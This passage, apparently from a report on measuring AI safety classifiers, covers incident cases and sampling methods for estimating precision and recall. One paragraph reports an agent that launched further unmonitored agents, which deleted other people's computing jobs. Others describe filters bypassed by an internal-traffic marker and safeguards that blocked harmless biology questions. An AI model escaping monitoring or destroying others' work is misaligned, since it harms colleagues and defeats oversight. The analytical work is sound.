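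The complaint also treats the public moderation model and ChatGPT's internal monitoring as one system. If they differ, the internal monitor may not have recorded the 0%. However, OpenAI has admitted in general terms that its monitoring misses some cases. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"* quotes the company on cases where "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing."

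One published comparison comes close to predicting the failure, although it tested the chat model's answers, not a classifier. In the GPT-5 system card from August 2025, which the complaint cites, GPT-4o, the model Raine used, scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single prompts and 73.5% in longer conversations. The two tests may also differ in difficulty, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. Still, OpenAI wrote the same month that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, and according to the complaint, Raine was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March.

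### 377 flags in one teenager's conversations

Most of the complaint's evidence points to a different failure, which was not acting on flagged messages. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 181 with a score above 50% and 23 above 90%, but never stopped a conversation. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

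The choice of threshold cannot explain this. A cut-off of 90% would have removed 94% of the flags and still left 23 about the same person. The classifier also would not have needed high recall to flag him. If it caught only 30% of harmful messages and its misses were independent, the chance of at least one flag in 20 such messages would be 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. A benchmark that scores single messages therefore understates how easily a system can detect a user who returns to a subject every day, and it does not measure what happens after detection.

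OpenAI disputes that its product caused the death. In its court reply, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. Both sides' figures could be correct, in which case the dispute is about whether repeated advice to seek help was an adequate response to hundreds of flags.

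OpenAI may also have let the conversation continue deliberately. The complaint alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". There is a real argument for this, since a person in crisis may be worse off if the chatbot stops replying. But under such a rule, flagging a message does not prevent the next reply, even if the classifier has 100% recall.

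### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a local school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, set out what had happened in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence:

- An automated system detected the account in June 2025.
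- Human reviewers found a violation of the usage policy, and OpenAI closed the account.
- The company did not find "credible and imminent planning", its standard for a referral, and did not tell the police.
- The attacker had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities released the name.

One lawsuit filed in April alleges that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that a safety team urged management to alert the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) covers another group of lawsuits from September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "completely untrue" that political or public relations concerns played a part (MobileSyrup, 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, according to DW.

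On the undisputed facts, the classifier correctly flagged the account in June 2025, which any benchmark would count as a true positive. The letter does not name the classifier, so OpenAI's public scores for violent text may not describe the system involved. The second account was missed by a separate tool that looks for banned users who return, an ability that datasets of harmful text do not test. The content classifier may also have missed something in the second account, but the letter does not describe that account's content.

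O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible and would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. The correct decision about the same conversations has therefore changed with the criteria, much as a label changes when a policy does.

In hindsight the earlier decision looks plainly wrong, but the reviewers could not have known the outcome when they made it. Kwon says ChatGPT has more than one billion users. Suppose ten of a billion users are planning an attack, and a referral rule catches nine of them while wrongly referring one in 100,000 of everyone else. The police would receive about 10,000 reports, nine of them about people planning an attack. A looser rule might still be justified, given the harm a missed attack can do. This case alone cannot establish that, because it does not cover the other accounts OpenAI banned for violent content, whose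 owners may never have hurt anyone.

### A harm outside the categories

The Raine complaint also describes a harm that a self-harm classifier would not be designed to detect. It alleges that ChatGPT drew the teenager away from his family by presenting itself as the only one who really knew him. In one reply, ChatGPT contrasted itself with his brother, saying that his brother had met only the version of him that he chose to show.

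None of the thirteen categories in OpenAI's public moderation model fits that reply. The reply contains no sexual content, hate, harassment, violence or illicit advice, and does not mention self-harm, so a classifier with perfect scores in all thirteen categories would let it through. Someone could find this gap by reading the list of categories, but not by testing the model on more data labelled with them.

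This is weaker evidence than the other cases because the harm is alleged and OpenAI may have had internal checks beyond the public categories. The complaint does quote OpenAI's admission of a related fault, that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

Companies extend their lists of harms as new concerns arise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes new classifiers for attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs and for work that would speed up the development of frontier AI. A general test of toxicity or violence doesn't measure how well these classifiers work.

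### Eleven months without a classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with the models and rate the answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges in that time.

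The cause was a marker that labelled the traffic as internal, which switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and its own teams had typed on these platforms. It rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff, 378 came from exercises in which people attacked a model on purpose, and the other 62 came from neither. But Sonnet 5 was also acting as a classifier, so the 1,197 excludes any harmful transcripts it failed to recognise.

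No dataset score could have revealed this failure, because nothing was wrong with the classifier itself and the contractors' route bypassed it. If a share c of harmful exchanges reaches a classifier with recall r, the system catches c × r of them. For example, if a tenth of harmful exchanges bypass a classifier with 95% recall, the system catches 85.5% of all harmful exchanges.

The absence of flags could have revealed the problem. The contractors had 133 million exchanges over eleven months, or about 400,000 a day. Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of live traffic elsewhere, and at that rate the contractors would have set off around 200 flags a day. The number might have been quite different because some contractors were paid to provoke the model, but it would hardly have been zero for eleven months.

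Such gaps may come to light only when something breaks. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the same disclosure, describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company's monitoring did not cover. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started others that also ran unmonitored. Anthropic noticed when the agents deleted other people's computing jobs. They might have gone on longer if they had done something less disruptive.

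### Harmless work blocked

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the company released Claude Fable 5 in June, it deliberately diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model and expected many false positives. An August update cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The system should now divert far fewer questions about symptoms or lab results, but it still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

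If the update let through nothing harmful, these figures suggest that at least 85% of the original classifier's diversions were unnecessary by the new standard, so its precision was at most 15%. By the launch standard, however, most of those diversions were correct, because the policy was to block nearly everything about biology. Measured precision for June could therefore have been very high or very low, depending on whether annotators labelled by subject or by danger.

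The scores published at launch did not show this. The system card reports very low rates of refusing harmless requests, but those rates cover the model's own refusals in areas such as general usage policy and user wellbeing. It also acknowledges that Anthropic prioritized the new classifiers' robustness and coverage and left precision for later. The launch announcement says the safeguards would "sometimes catch harmless requests".

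Some users triggered the safeguards far more often than the average, which was under 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%, so the score reflected Opus 4.8's work.

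Public data could have exposed this failure more easily than any other in this section. A few hundred ordinary questions about health and school biology would have been enough. ProgramBench did expose part of the problem, although it was designed to measure programming skill.

### Counting failures without a total

Incidents reveal only some of a classifier's misses. The number that becomes public depends on three things:

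public misses = harmful items × (1 − recall) × chance that a miss becomes public.

Suppose a chatbot has a million harmful conversations in a year, and the press reports 20 that its classifier missed. The table shows three ways to arrive at 20 reported misses.

| Recall | Missed conversations | Chance that a miss becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
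| 50% | 500,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

Nobody knows the chance in the last column, so the 20 reports are consistent with either an excellent classifier or a poor one. A rise to 40 the next year could mean that recall had fallen, that the product had gained users, or that lawyers had started to look for such cases.

Counts of successful detections also don't show how much a classifier missed. Anthropic made 15,079 reports of suspected child abuse material or exploitation to the US hotline in the first half of 2026, and 2,018 of them came from a classifier that looks for new images. Assuming each of those 2,018 reports correctly identified one image, the classifier's recall would be 90% if the service had about 2,240 such images and 20% if it had about 10,090.

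Publicity also depends heavily on the kind of harm. A death or a mass shooting leads to investigations, while an insult that a filter misses usually leads to nothing. Even a death may not be traced to a chatbot. The Raine complaint says OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if the parents had not searched their son's devices. One event can also produce many records. MobileSyrup reports 30 new lawsuits in September 2026 alone over the Tumbler Ridge attack, so a tally of lawsuits would include that attack dozens of times.

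Differences in disclosure distort comparisons between companies. The public knows about the 133 million exchanges because Anthropic looked for the problem and published what it found. A competitor with a larger gap that published no such report would have a cleaner public record. Thezvi makes a similar point and counts the disclosure slightly in Anthropic's favour, assuming the company is not withholding something worse.

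Incident records contain almost no false alarms. A patient whose question about a blood test goes to a weaker model is unlikely to call a journalist or a lawyer. The problems with Fable 5 became news partly because professional testers encountered them and could measure them. This imbalance can push operators towards flagging too much, because a publicised miss gives a company a strong reason to lower its thresholds, while the people it then wrongly flags do not appear in any count of incidents. OpenAI's promise after Tumbler Ridge to review the thresholds of its violence detectors may well be right, but judging the result would also require the number of false referrals.

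### Claims that incidents can refute

A single confirmed miss disproves a claim that a classifier never misses, but a claimed recall of 99.8% allows for 2,000 misses in every million harmful items. Testing such a claim requires a count of confirmed misses, M, and an upper limit on the number of harmful items, H. Recall can then be no higher than 1 − M/H. If a company estimates that its service received at most 10,000 harmful images in a quarter, and outsiders confirm that 300 got through, recall was at most 97%. It could be far lower, since the outsiders will not have found every miss.

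Incidents are more conclusive about claims that do not involve a rate. Finding one route without a classifier disproves the claim that the classifier screens all traffic. One harmful reply that fits no category shows that the list of harm categories is incomplete, however rare such replies are. Engineers can start fixing either problem without knowing how often it occurs.

Estimating recall requires a sample in which missed items have a known chance of being included. The 27 unsafe posts in the Bluesky audit could be used to set limits on recall because they came from a random sample, whereas 27 news stories about unsafe posts would not have narrowed the range.

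## Estimating precision and recall from samples of live traffic

An operator can estimate precision by checking a random sample of flagged items. Recall is harder to estimate because it also depends on the harmful items the classifier missed, which may be fewer than one in a thousand of the unflagged items. One reviewer can check a few hundred short flagged comments in an hour, but a useful estimate of recall can take the same person weeks.

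### One sample for precision, another for recall

If reviewers check 400 random flags and find 320 of them correct, precision is 80%, give or take 4 percentage points. The margin does not depend on how rare the harm is in overall traffic. Labelling can still be difficult because many wrong flags are borderline cases, as Wei and colleagues note.

A sample of flags contains no missed items, so recall also requires a sample of unflagged ones. Call the number of flagged items F, precision p, the number of unflagged items U, and the share of unflagged items that are harmful m. The classifier caught F × p harmful items and missed U × m, so

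recall = F × p / (F × p + U × m).

The operator can count F and U exactly and needs samples only to estimate p and m. The ten-keyword filter that Wei and colleagues ran on CivilComments caught about 33,000 toxic comments. Of the 1.64 million comments it left in place, about 67,000 (4.1%) were toxic, so its recall was 33,000 / 100,000, or 33%.

The paper calls m the "false negative rate", a term that usually means 1 − recall. Here m is 4.1% and 1 − recall is 67%, so a reader who confused the two would think the filter missed very little.

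### How many labels a rare harm needs

Suppose reviewers label n random unflagged items. The standard error of their estimate of m is √(m(1 − m)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. To get within 20% of the true value, the margin has to equal 0.2 × m. Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − m) / m ≈ 96 × (1 − m) / m.

The sample has to contain about 96 harmful items, however many harmless ones reviewers must read to find them. The table also shows how long the review would take one person at 600 comments an hour, the rate in the Reddit study by Wei and colleagues.

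| Harmful share (m) | Labels for a margin of 20% | Hours | Labels for a margin of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 2,200 | 4 | 9,000 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 16 | 38,000 |
| 0.29% | 33,000 | 55 | 132,000 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 160 | 384,000 |

The third row uses a real base rate from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which estimates that about 0.29% of tweets are hate speech, based on random samples with every language weighted equally. Singh and colleagues found 27 unsafe posts among 1,000 random Bluesky posts, and the same formula gives a relative margin of error of about 37% for that share.

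A 20% margin on m leaves the keyword filter's recall between 29% and 38%. For a classifier with 90% recall, the same margin leaves recall between 88% and 92%, a narrower range than most operators need. But a better classifier misses fewer harmful items, so the same margin takes more labels. If 0.1% of all items are harmful and the classifier catches 90% of them, m is about 0.01%, and a 20% margin requires about 960,000 labels. Even a 50% margin, which would put recall between 86% and 95%, requires about 154,000.

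Recall is hard to estimate from a small sample that contains no harmful items. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of a million items, 900 of them correctly, and reviewers find nothing harmful in 1,000 random unflagged items. At 95% confidence, as many as 0.3% of the unflagged items could still be harmful, which would mean about 3,000 missed items. Recall could be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

### Stratified sampling

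Most of the labels in a random sample go to items that are obviously harmless. Wei and colleagues reduce this waste with a second classifier, which only helps to choose what people label:

1. The second classifier scores every unflagged item.
2. The operator sorts the items by score and divides them into bins of equal size, called quantile bins.
3. Reviewers label a small random pilot sample from each bin.
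4. The operator uses the pilot to decide how many labels each bin should get. A bin with N items and a harm rate of h gets labels in proportion to N × √(h(1 − h)), so more labels go where the answers vary more.
5. Reviewers label the remaining items, and the operator averages the bins' harm rates, weighting each by the bin's share of all unflagged items.

If the researchers found no harm in a bin during the pilot, the formula would give that bin no more labels. To prevent this, they add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot when they allocate the labels.

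Suppose a forum's classifier flagged 40,000 comments with a precision of 75%, so 30,000 of them were harmful. It left 900,000 comments unflagged, and the operator has a budget of 1,500 labels, including a pilot of 100 in each of three bins.

| Bin | Comments | Harmful in pilot | Total labels | Harmful among them | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 300,000 | 0 of 100 | 256 | 1 | 0.4% |
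| Middle scores | 300,000 | 2 of 100 | 439 | 8 | 1.8% |
| Highest scores | 300,000 | 10 of 100 | 805 | 81 | 10.1% |

Including the imaginary items, the pilot's harm rate in the top bin is 11/102, which makes √(h(1 − h)) equal to 0.31. The values for the other two bins are 0.17 and 0.10, so the top bin gets 54% of the labels.

The bins are equally large, so the estimate of m is the plain average of their harm rates, 4.1%. That means about 36,800 missed comments and a recall of 45%. The 95% margin of error on m is about 0.85 percentage points, which puts recall between 40% and 51% if the precision is exact. A random sample would have needed about 2,100 labels for the same margin.

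The weighting is essential because the operator oversampled comments from the top bin. Reviewers found 90 harmful comments among 1,500, or 6%, and using that inflated rate as m would give a recall of 36%.

On CivilComments, Wei and colleagues used eight bins, with a pilot of 50 labels in each. Their best practical set-up needed about 940 labels, compared with 2,247 for a random sample. A much simpler second classifier, which used only single words, still reduced the number to 1,242. Adding many more bins did not help because the pilots used too many labels.

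The savings were smaller for personal attacks in six Reddit forums, where stratifying reduced the labels needed by 15% to 42%. The second classifier was trained on a seventh forum, so this test is more realistic than the one on CivilComments, where it was trained on comments from the same source.

A poor second classifier makes the estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people label a random sample of items from every bin as harmful or not, and the weights come from the known bin sizes. If the second classifier assigned scores at random, every bin would have about the same harm rate, and the method would be roughly as efficient as ordinary random sampling.

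### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each item its own chance of selection instead of putting items into bins. If the chance is proportional to a risk score, an item with a score of 0.9 is 90 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a score of 0.01. To cancel this preference for risky items, the estimate weights each selected item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the low-scoring item counts 90 times as much as the high-scoring one. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) develops a version for evaluating classifiers that updates the selection chances as labels arrive.

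Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025), in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, used the method to estimate what is in effect the recall of police flags in Sweden. Officers mark a crime report if they suspect a hate motive, and experts check the marked reports. In 2022 the experts confirmed 2,695 hate crimes, but nobody knew how many the officers had missed among roughly 1.46 million reports. The researchers trained a classifier on earlier reports and drew 200 reports from 2022, with each report's chance of selection proportional to its classifier score.

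From those 200 labels, they estimated that there were 6,051 hate crimes, with a 95% interval from 4,955 to 7,147. The police flags therefore had a recall of about 45% (between 38% and 54%). A random sample would have needed about 28,000 labels for the same accuracy. One of the researchers did the labelling, so the labels may be less reliable than the experts'.

Pinterest has used importance sampling every day for more than a year to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, an item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content can still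 enter the sample.

Favouring risky items too strongly when sampling makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Pinterest's researchers raised the risk scores to the fourth power, which increased violations to 20% of the sample. But the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the original scores, because a few unlikely selections had very large weights. When the researchers instead made the scores less accurate, the estimate stayed essentially unbiased and the interval widened by up to 63%.

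An operator can use one labelled sample of all traffic for several estimates. If it stores each item's classifier score and chance of selection, it can recalculate precision and recall for other thresholds without new labels. Pinterest uses a single daily sample to compare countries and parts of its app.

### Combining machine labels with human ones

Language models can label far more items than people can, but their errors bias the result. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, uses a small human-labelled sample to remove that bias. In its simplest form,

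estimate = machine's harm rate on all other items + (human harm rate − machine's harm rate) on the human-labelled sample.

If the machine overestimates harm by half a point on average, the first term is half a point too high and the term in brackets subtracts the same amount. The estimate is therefore unbiased even when the machine is inaccurate, as long as people label a random sample of the same traffic.

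*PPI++* (2023) extends the method with an adjustable weight on the machine labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, in which this weight, λ, multiplies both machine rates. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only human labels, and when λ is 1, it is the simple form above.

Suppose a language model marks 1.5% of a million unflagged messages as harmful. People label another 5,000 random messages and find 60 harmful ones. The model marks 80 of the same 5,000 as harmful, including 50 of the 60 that people found.

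| Method | Estimate of m | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.20% | ±0.30 points |
| Full weight on machine labels (λ = 1) | 1.10% | ±0.25 points |
| Best weight (λ = 0.62) | 1.14% | ±0.21 points |

People alone would need about 10,300 labels to reach the margin in the last row, so the million machine labels replace about 5,300 human ones here. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 40 messages on which the model and the people disagree, which limits the gain. A more accurate model would help more than another million labels from the same one.

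Pinterest also reuses labels to save money. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, sort content into buckets by classifier score and take each bucket's violation rate from the daily sample. They then need only the number of views in each bucket to measure a product experiment. The system covers about 100 experiments a day and adds no labelling cost. In about 300 audits, its 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling by a language model 92% of the time.

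This shortcut assumes that each bucket's violation rate is the same in the experiment as in ordinary traffic. In one test of a stricter filter, direct labelling showed that the target content fell by 19%, while the shortcut gave an estimate of 27%. For a second filter, the fall was 24% by direct labelling and 36% by the shortcut. This may be because the filters used the same scores as the shortcut. Removing high-scoring items lowers an estimate based on those scores, even if some of the removed items were harmless. To measure how well a filter works, an operator should therefore label new samples after introducing it.

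### When the scores miss the harm

Methods that use scores to choose what people label are least reliable when harm is very rare and the classifier is confidently wrong. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found this in credit card data with 223 frauds among 142,404 transactions. When they labelled 2.5% of the transactions, the 95% intervals from random sampling, with or without prediction-powered inference, contained the true fraud rate 92% of the time. Intervals from three methods that used scores to choose transactions contained it only 63% to 82% of the time.

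The classifier had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues point out that a sample that misses these frauds can give an estimate that is too low and too certain, and they suspect this contributed to the failures. The methods are unbiased because a sample that includes such a fraud gives a much higher estimate. But an operator draws only one sample, and if it contains none of these frauds, they cannot tell whether any exist. Estimating recall is difficult for the same reason, since the harmful items most worth finding are those that classifiers score as harmless.

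Stratified sampling can fail in a similar way. Waldetoft and colleagues also tried it with two bins and found no hate crimes in a random sample of 100 reports that their classifier had classified as harmless. The usual formula therefore treated the harm rate in that bin as exactly zero and gave a total of 4,618 hate crimes, with a standard error of 263, half that of the importance-sampling estimate. But even if 1% of the roughly 1.46 million reports in that bin were hate crimes, which would be about 14,600, a random sample of 100 would contain none more than a third of the time.

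Yue and Vance tested several of these methods on moderation data in 2026, in simulated audits of comments from news sites, Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, and of chatbot dialogues. With 250 human labels, the 95% intervals of *PPI++* contained the true value 89% of the time on average, but only 55% of the time in the worst case. The researchers' own method, Threadsafe, never fell below about 92%. It chooses comments by score, but with two safeguards:

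- It selects at least a tenth of each batch after the pilot uniformly at random, so no comment has a negligible chance of selection.
- It moves uncertain predictions towards 50%, so an early mistake by the model does not exclude comments that it wrongly considers harmless.

Most of the tests concerned trends, such as whether toxicity rises deeper in a conversation, and none measured a classifier's recall. The intervals were also reliable for the base rate, which the method was not designed to estimate. Operators can adopt both safeguards with little effort, and should also report how many harmful items an estimate is based on, because a narrow interval based on only three deserves little trust.

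### Items or views

To measure how much harm people see, the operator of a social network should weight its sample by views. If 99 missed posts have ten views each and one has a million, a random draw from the posts picks the viral one 1% of the time, while a random draw from their views picks it 99.9% of the time. Weighting by views therefore gives a much steadier estimate of the harm rate, though a single misjudged viral post can distort it. Before accepting a suspicious result, Pinterest has experts review the violations that influenced it most.

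Items are the better unit for judging the classifier's decisions. A wrongly removed post is a wrong decision about its author, however many people would have read it. Recall by views is also hard to measure, because an operator can only predict how many people would have seen the blocked posts, for example from the account's usual audience. But Wei and colleagues suggest that views may be more appropriate even for recall on a service like Snapchat, where most content is not public.

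Neither unit shows how many people encounter harm. If 0.1% of views are harmful and everyone sees 200 items a day, harmful views spread evenly across users reach about 18% of them each day. If the same harmful views all go to 1% of users, a tenth of what those users see is harmful and everyone else sees none. To tell these situations apart, the operator has to sample users first and then views within each user's day. Usually only one person reads an AI assistant's reply, so counting views adds little for assistants, and the useful choice of unit is between messages, conversations and users.

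### Limits on sampling live traffic

Reviewers can label only the text that the operator has kept. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system for screening the traffic of AI agents whose routine metrics contain identifiers and totals but no prompts or replies. This protects users' privacy and still lets the operator calculate the system's block rate, but not how often its decisions are correct. An operator with short retention periods therefore has to select a random sample before deleting the text and store it securely until reviewers have labeled it.

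Privacy rules can also exclude part of the traffic. Suppose contracts forbid an AI company from reading business customers' harmful and harmless messages alike, and these customers send 30% of all harmful messages. If recall on the rest is 80%, overall recall could be from 56% to 86%. Wei and colleagues note that labelling even public posts can count as processing personal data under European privacy law, and they rely on the law's provisions for scientific research.

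Deleted content causes a related problem for outside auditors. In the Reddit study, Wei and colleagues had incomplete records of removed comments, so they could not measure precision. They could calculate only an upper limit on recall, by assuming that every removal was a correctly identified personal attack. In the politics forum the limit was about 10%, which shows that moderators left most personal attacks in place. In the legal advice forum it was 84%, which is much less informative because moderators there also remove many comments for being off topic.

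Better sampling does not necessarily reduce reviewers' exposure to harmful material. In the three-bin example, reviewers would read 90 harmful comments, while a random sample with the same margin of error would contain about 86. Stratifying means they read about 600 fewer harmless comments, so a larger share of what they read is harmful. Pinterest has a language model label most items and uses trained professionals only for checks. This reduces human exposure, but when harm is rare, even a small false-positive rate in the model can distort the estimate.

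Some harms are visible only across many conversations. A scammer may send a thousand people the same friendly greeting, and someone who wants instructions for a weapon may ask for one harmless-looking step at a time. A reviewer who saw only one of these messages would correctly label it harmless, so the estimated recall would be too high. The operator has to sample accounts or groups of related accounts instead. If one account in 10,000 behaves this way, a random sample would need about 960,000 accounts to estimate the rate within 20%. Importance sampling could reduce that number, but reviewers would still have to read people's entire histories, which intrudes on privacy much more than reading single messages.

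When an operator blocks content, it cannot observe what that content would have led to. If a filter stops a prompt, reviewers can judge whether the prompt broke the rules, but they cannot see whether the assistant would have refused anyway. The operator can generate the reply without sending it to the user and have reviewers judge it. This would show how many harmful replies the filter prevented, but not what the user would have asked next. On a social network, the operator could let a small random share of flagged posts through to see how many people view or report them. That may be acceptable for mild insults, but not for threats or child abuse images.

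## Tests before release and what developers should publish

Before launch, developers have no live traffic to sample, so they have to forecast how a classifier will perform, usually starting from a benchmark score. The forecast improves if they score each kind of content separately and weight each score by the share of that content they expect from their own users.

### Reweighting a benchmark

Suppose a company plans to launch a homework assistant for teenagers and tests a guard model on 2,200 public messages.

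| Kind of message | Test items | Flagged | Expected share in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: requests for dangerous instructions | 300 | 285 (95%) | 10% of harmful messages |
| Harmful: self-harm | 200 | 160 (80%) | 30% of harmful messages |
| Harmful: bullying | 200 | 120 (60%) | 60% of harmful messages |
| Harmless: ordinary schoolwork | 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) | 97% of harmless messages |
| Harmless: sensitive subjects such as drugs or war | 500 | 60 (12%) | 3% of harmless messages |

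On the benchmark as a whole, the guard has a recall of 81%, a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a precision of 90%. The company can turn these results into a forecast in three steps:

1. Weight the recall on each kind of harmful message by its expected share: 0.10 × 95% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.60 × 60% = 69.5%.
2. Do the same for the false-positive rate: 0.97 × 0.5% + 0.03 × 12% = 0.845%.
3. Put both into Bayes' rule with the expected base rate. If 0.3% of messages are harmful, precision is 0.003 × 0.695 / (0.003 × 0.695 + 0.997 × 0.00845), or 20%.

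Recall falls because the guard is weakest on bullying, which the company expects to be the most common harm. The false-positive rate is a fifth of the benchmark's, since few students will ask about sensitive subjects. Precision still drops from 90% to 20% because harmful messages are so rare.

Several of these inputs are guesses, and even the measured ones are uncertain. For example, five false alarms in 1,000 ordinary messages give a 95% confidence interval of 0.16% to 1.16% for the true rate. The table shows how the forecast changes when one input varies and the others stay at their central values.

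| Input that changes | Range | Forecast precision |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% to 1% | 8% to 45% |
| Sensitive subjects, as a share of harmless messages | 10% to 1% | 11% to 25% |
| False-positive rate on ordinary schoolwork | 1.16% to 0.16% | 12% to 29% |
| All three together | Worst case to best case | 3% to 72% |

Even with a forecast as wide as 3% to 72%, the company can decide not to let the guard suspend accounts automatically, because more than a quarter of the flags would be wrong in the best case. The table also suggests measuring the base rate next. If one person spent a day labelling 5,000 random messages from a small closed test, they would find about 15 harmful ones. That would put the base rate between roughly 0.15% and 0.45%, and the forecast between 11% and 27% with the other inputs at their central values.

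The calculation assumes that live messages of each kind are as easy to classify as the test messages. If students bully each other in slang and the guard catches only 30% of the bullying, overall recall falls from 69.5% to 51.5%, and missed harm rises by about 60%. Precision falls only from 20% to 15%, so reviewers who checked only flagged messages might not notice.

The forecast also assumes the table covers every kind of message. Suppose 1% of harmless messages are violent scenes from students' short stories, a kind missing from the benchmark, and the guard flags half of them. The false-positive rate rises to 1.34% and precision drops to 13.5%. The forecast also fails if the labels follow a different policy, the product uses another threshold, or the guard was trained on the test items. Reweighting cannot account for users who learn to get around the guard after launch.

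### Silent trials

Once a product has traffic, the operator can run a new classifier in a silent trial, recording its scores on real messages without acting on the messages or the users who sent them. Reviewers then label a sample of both flagged and unflagged messages. If the operator uses the scores to choose a threshold, it should confirm the choice on a later week's traffic.

A silent trial is particularly good for comparing two classifiers, because both score the same traffic and reviewers can skip the messages on which they agree. Suppose each classifier flags 1,000 messages, 800 of which both flag. Reviewers need to read only the 400 messages that one flagged and the other did not. If 120 of the first classifier's 200 extra flags are correct and only 40 of the second's are, the first catches 80 more harmful messages and its precision is eight percentage points higher, but the recall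 of both remains unknown.

The labels should come from people, or from a model that people have checked. Zhang and colleagues used a stronger classifier's flags as their reference. Such flags are quicker to get, but comparing against them measures only how closely two models agree.

Silent trials raise an ethical problem because harmful content gets through while the operator watches. The operator can reduce this harm by leaving the old safeguard on and having people act on the most serious flags. But the old safeguard then stops some harmful conversations before they develop, so the trial no longer shows what the new classifier would face alone. The trial also cannot show how people respond to being blocked by the new classifier, since its flags block nobody. A cautious operator would follow the trial with a limited release, in which flags have consequences for a small share of users.

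Before a product has users, developers can only simulate its traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "deployment simulation" among the company's methods for studying its language models, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. For a classifier, simulated traffic can reveal software faults and obvious false alarms. But the designers of a simulation choose its base rate, so that rate can't replace an estimate from real users.

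### Tests split by date and private tests

Developers usually divide labelled data into training and test sets at random, so both contain messages from the same weeks, with the same slang and news events. A live classifier always works on messages written after its training data. Developers can imitate this by training on messages written before a certain date and testing on later ones.

Suppose a team has a year of labelled messages and trains a classifier on January to June.

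| Test messages | Recall |
|---|---|
| January to June, held out at random | 90% |
| July | 86% |
| September | 80% |
| December | 71% |

If the team retrains on the whole year and uses the new classifier in March, three months after its training data end, the September result is the best guide. It gives a forecast of 80%, and performance will get worse until the next retraining. The team should first remove copies of the same viral text from the later months and label everything under one policy, or the measured decline will reflect more than changes in language. The method also assumes that language will change about as fast as it did last year, but a war or an election could alter that pace.

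Public tests become less informative as developers train on them. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.5. The company had reported training only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, but its training data had also included the public test questions. It replaced a chart of public test scores with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on. Without that set, the correction would have left readers with no usable score. Developers can use the same remedy for safety classifiers by testing them on data kept out of training.

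A private test set also becomes outdated, and each reported score gives developers a little information about it. An evaluator could keep 1,000 private items, replace the oldest 250 every quarter, and publish the retired items so that outsiders can check the labels. Since 750 items stay the same from one quarter to the next, the evaluator can tell whether a lower score comes from a worse classifier or from harder new items. Limiting the number of submissions would make it harder to tune a classifier to the set.

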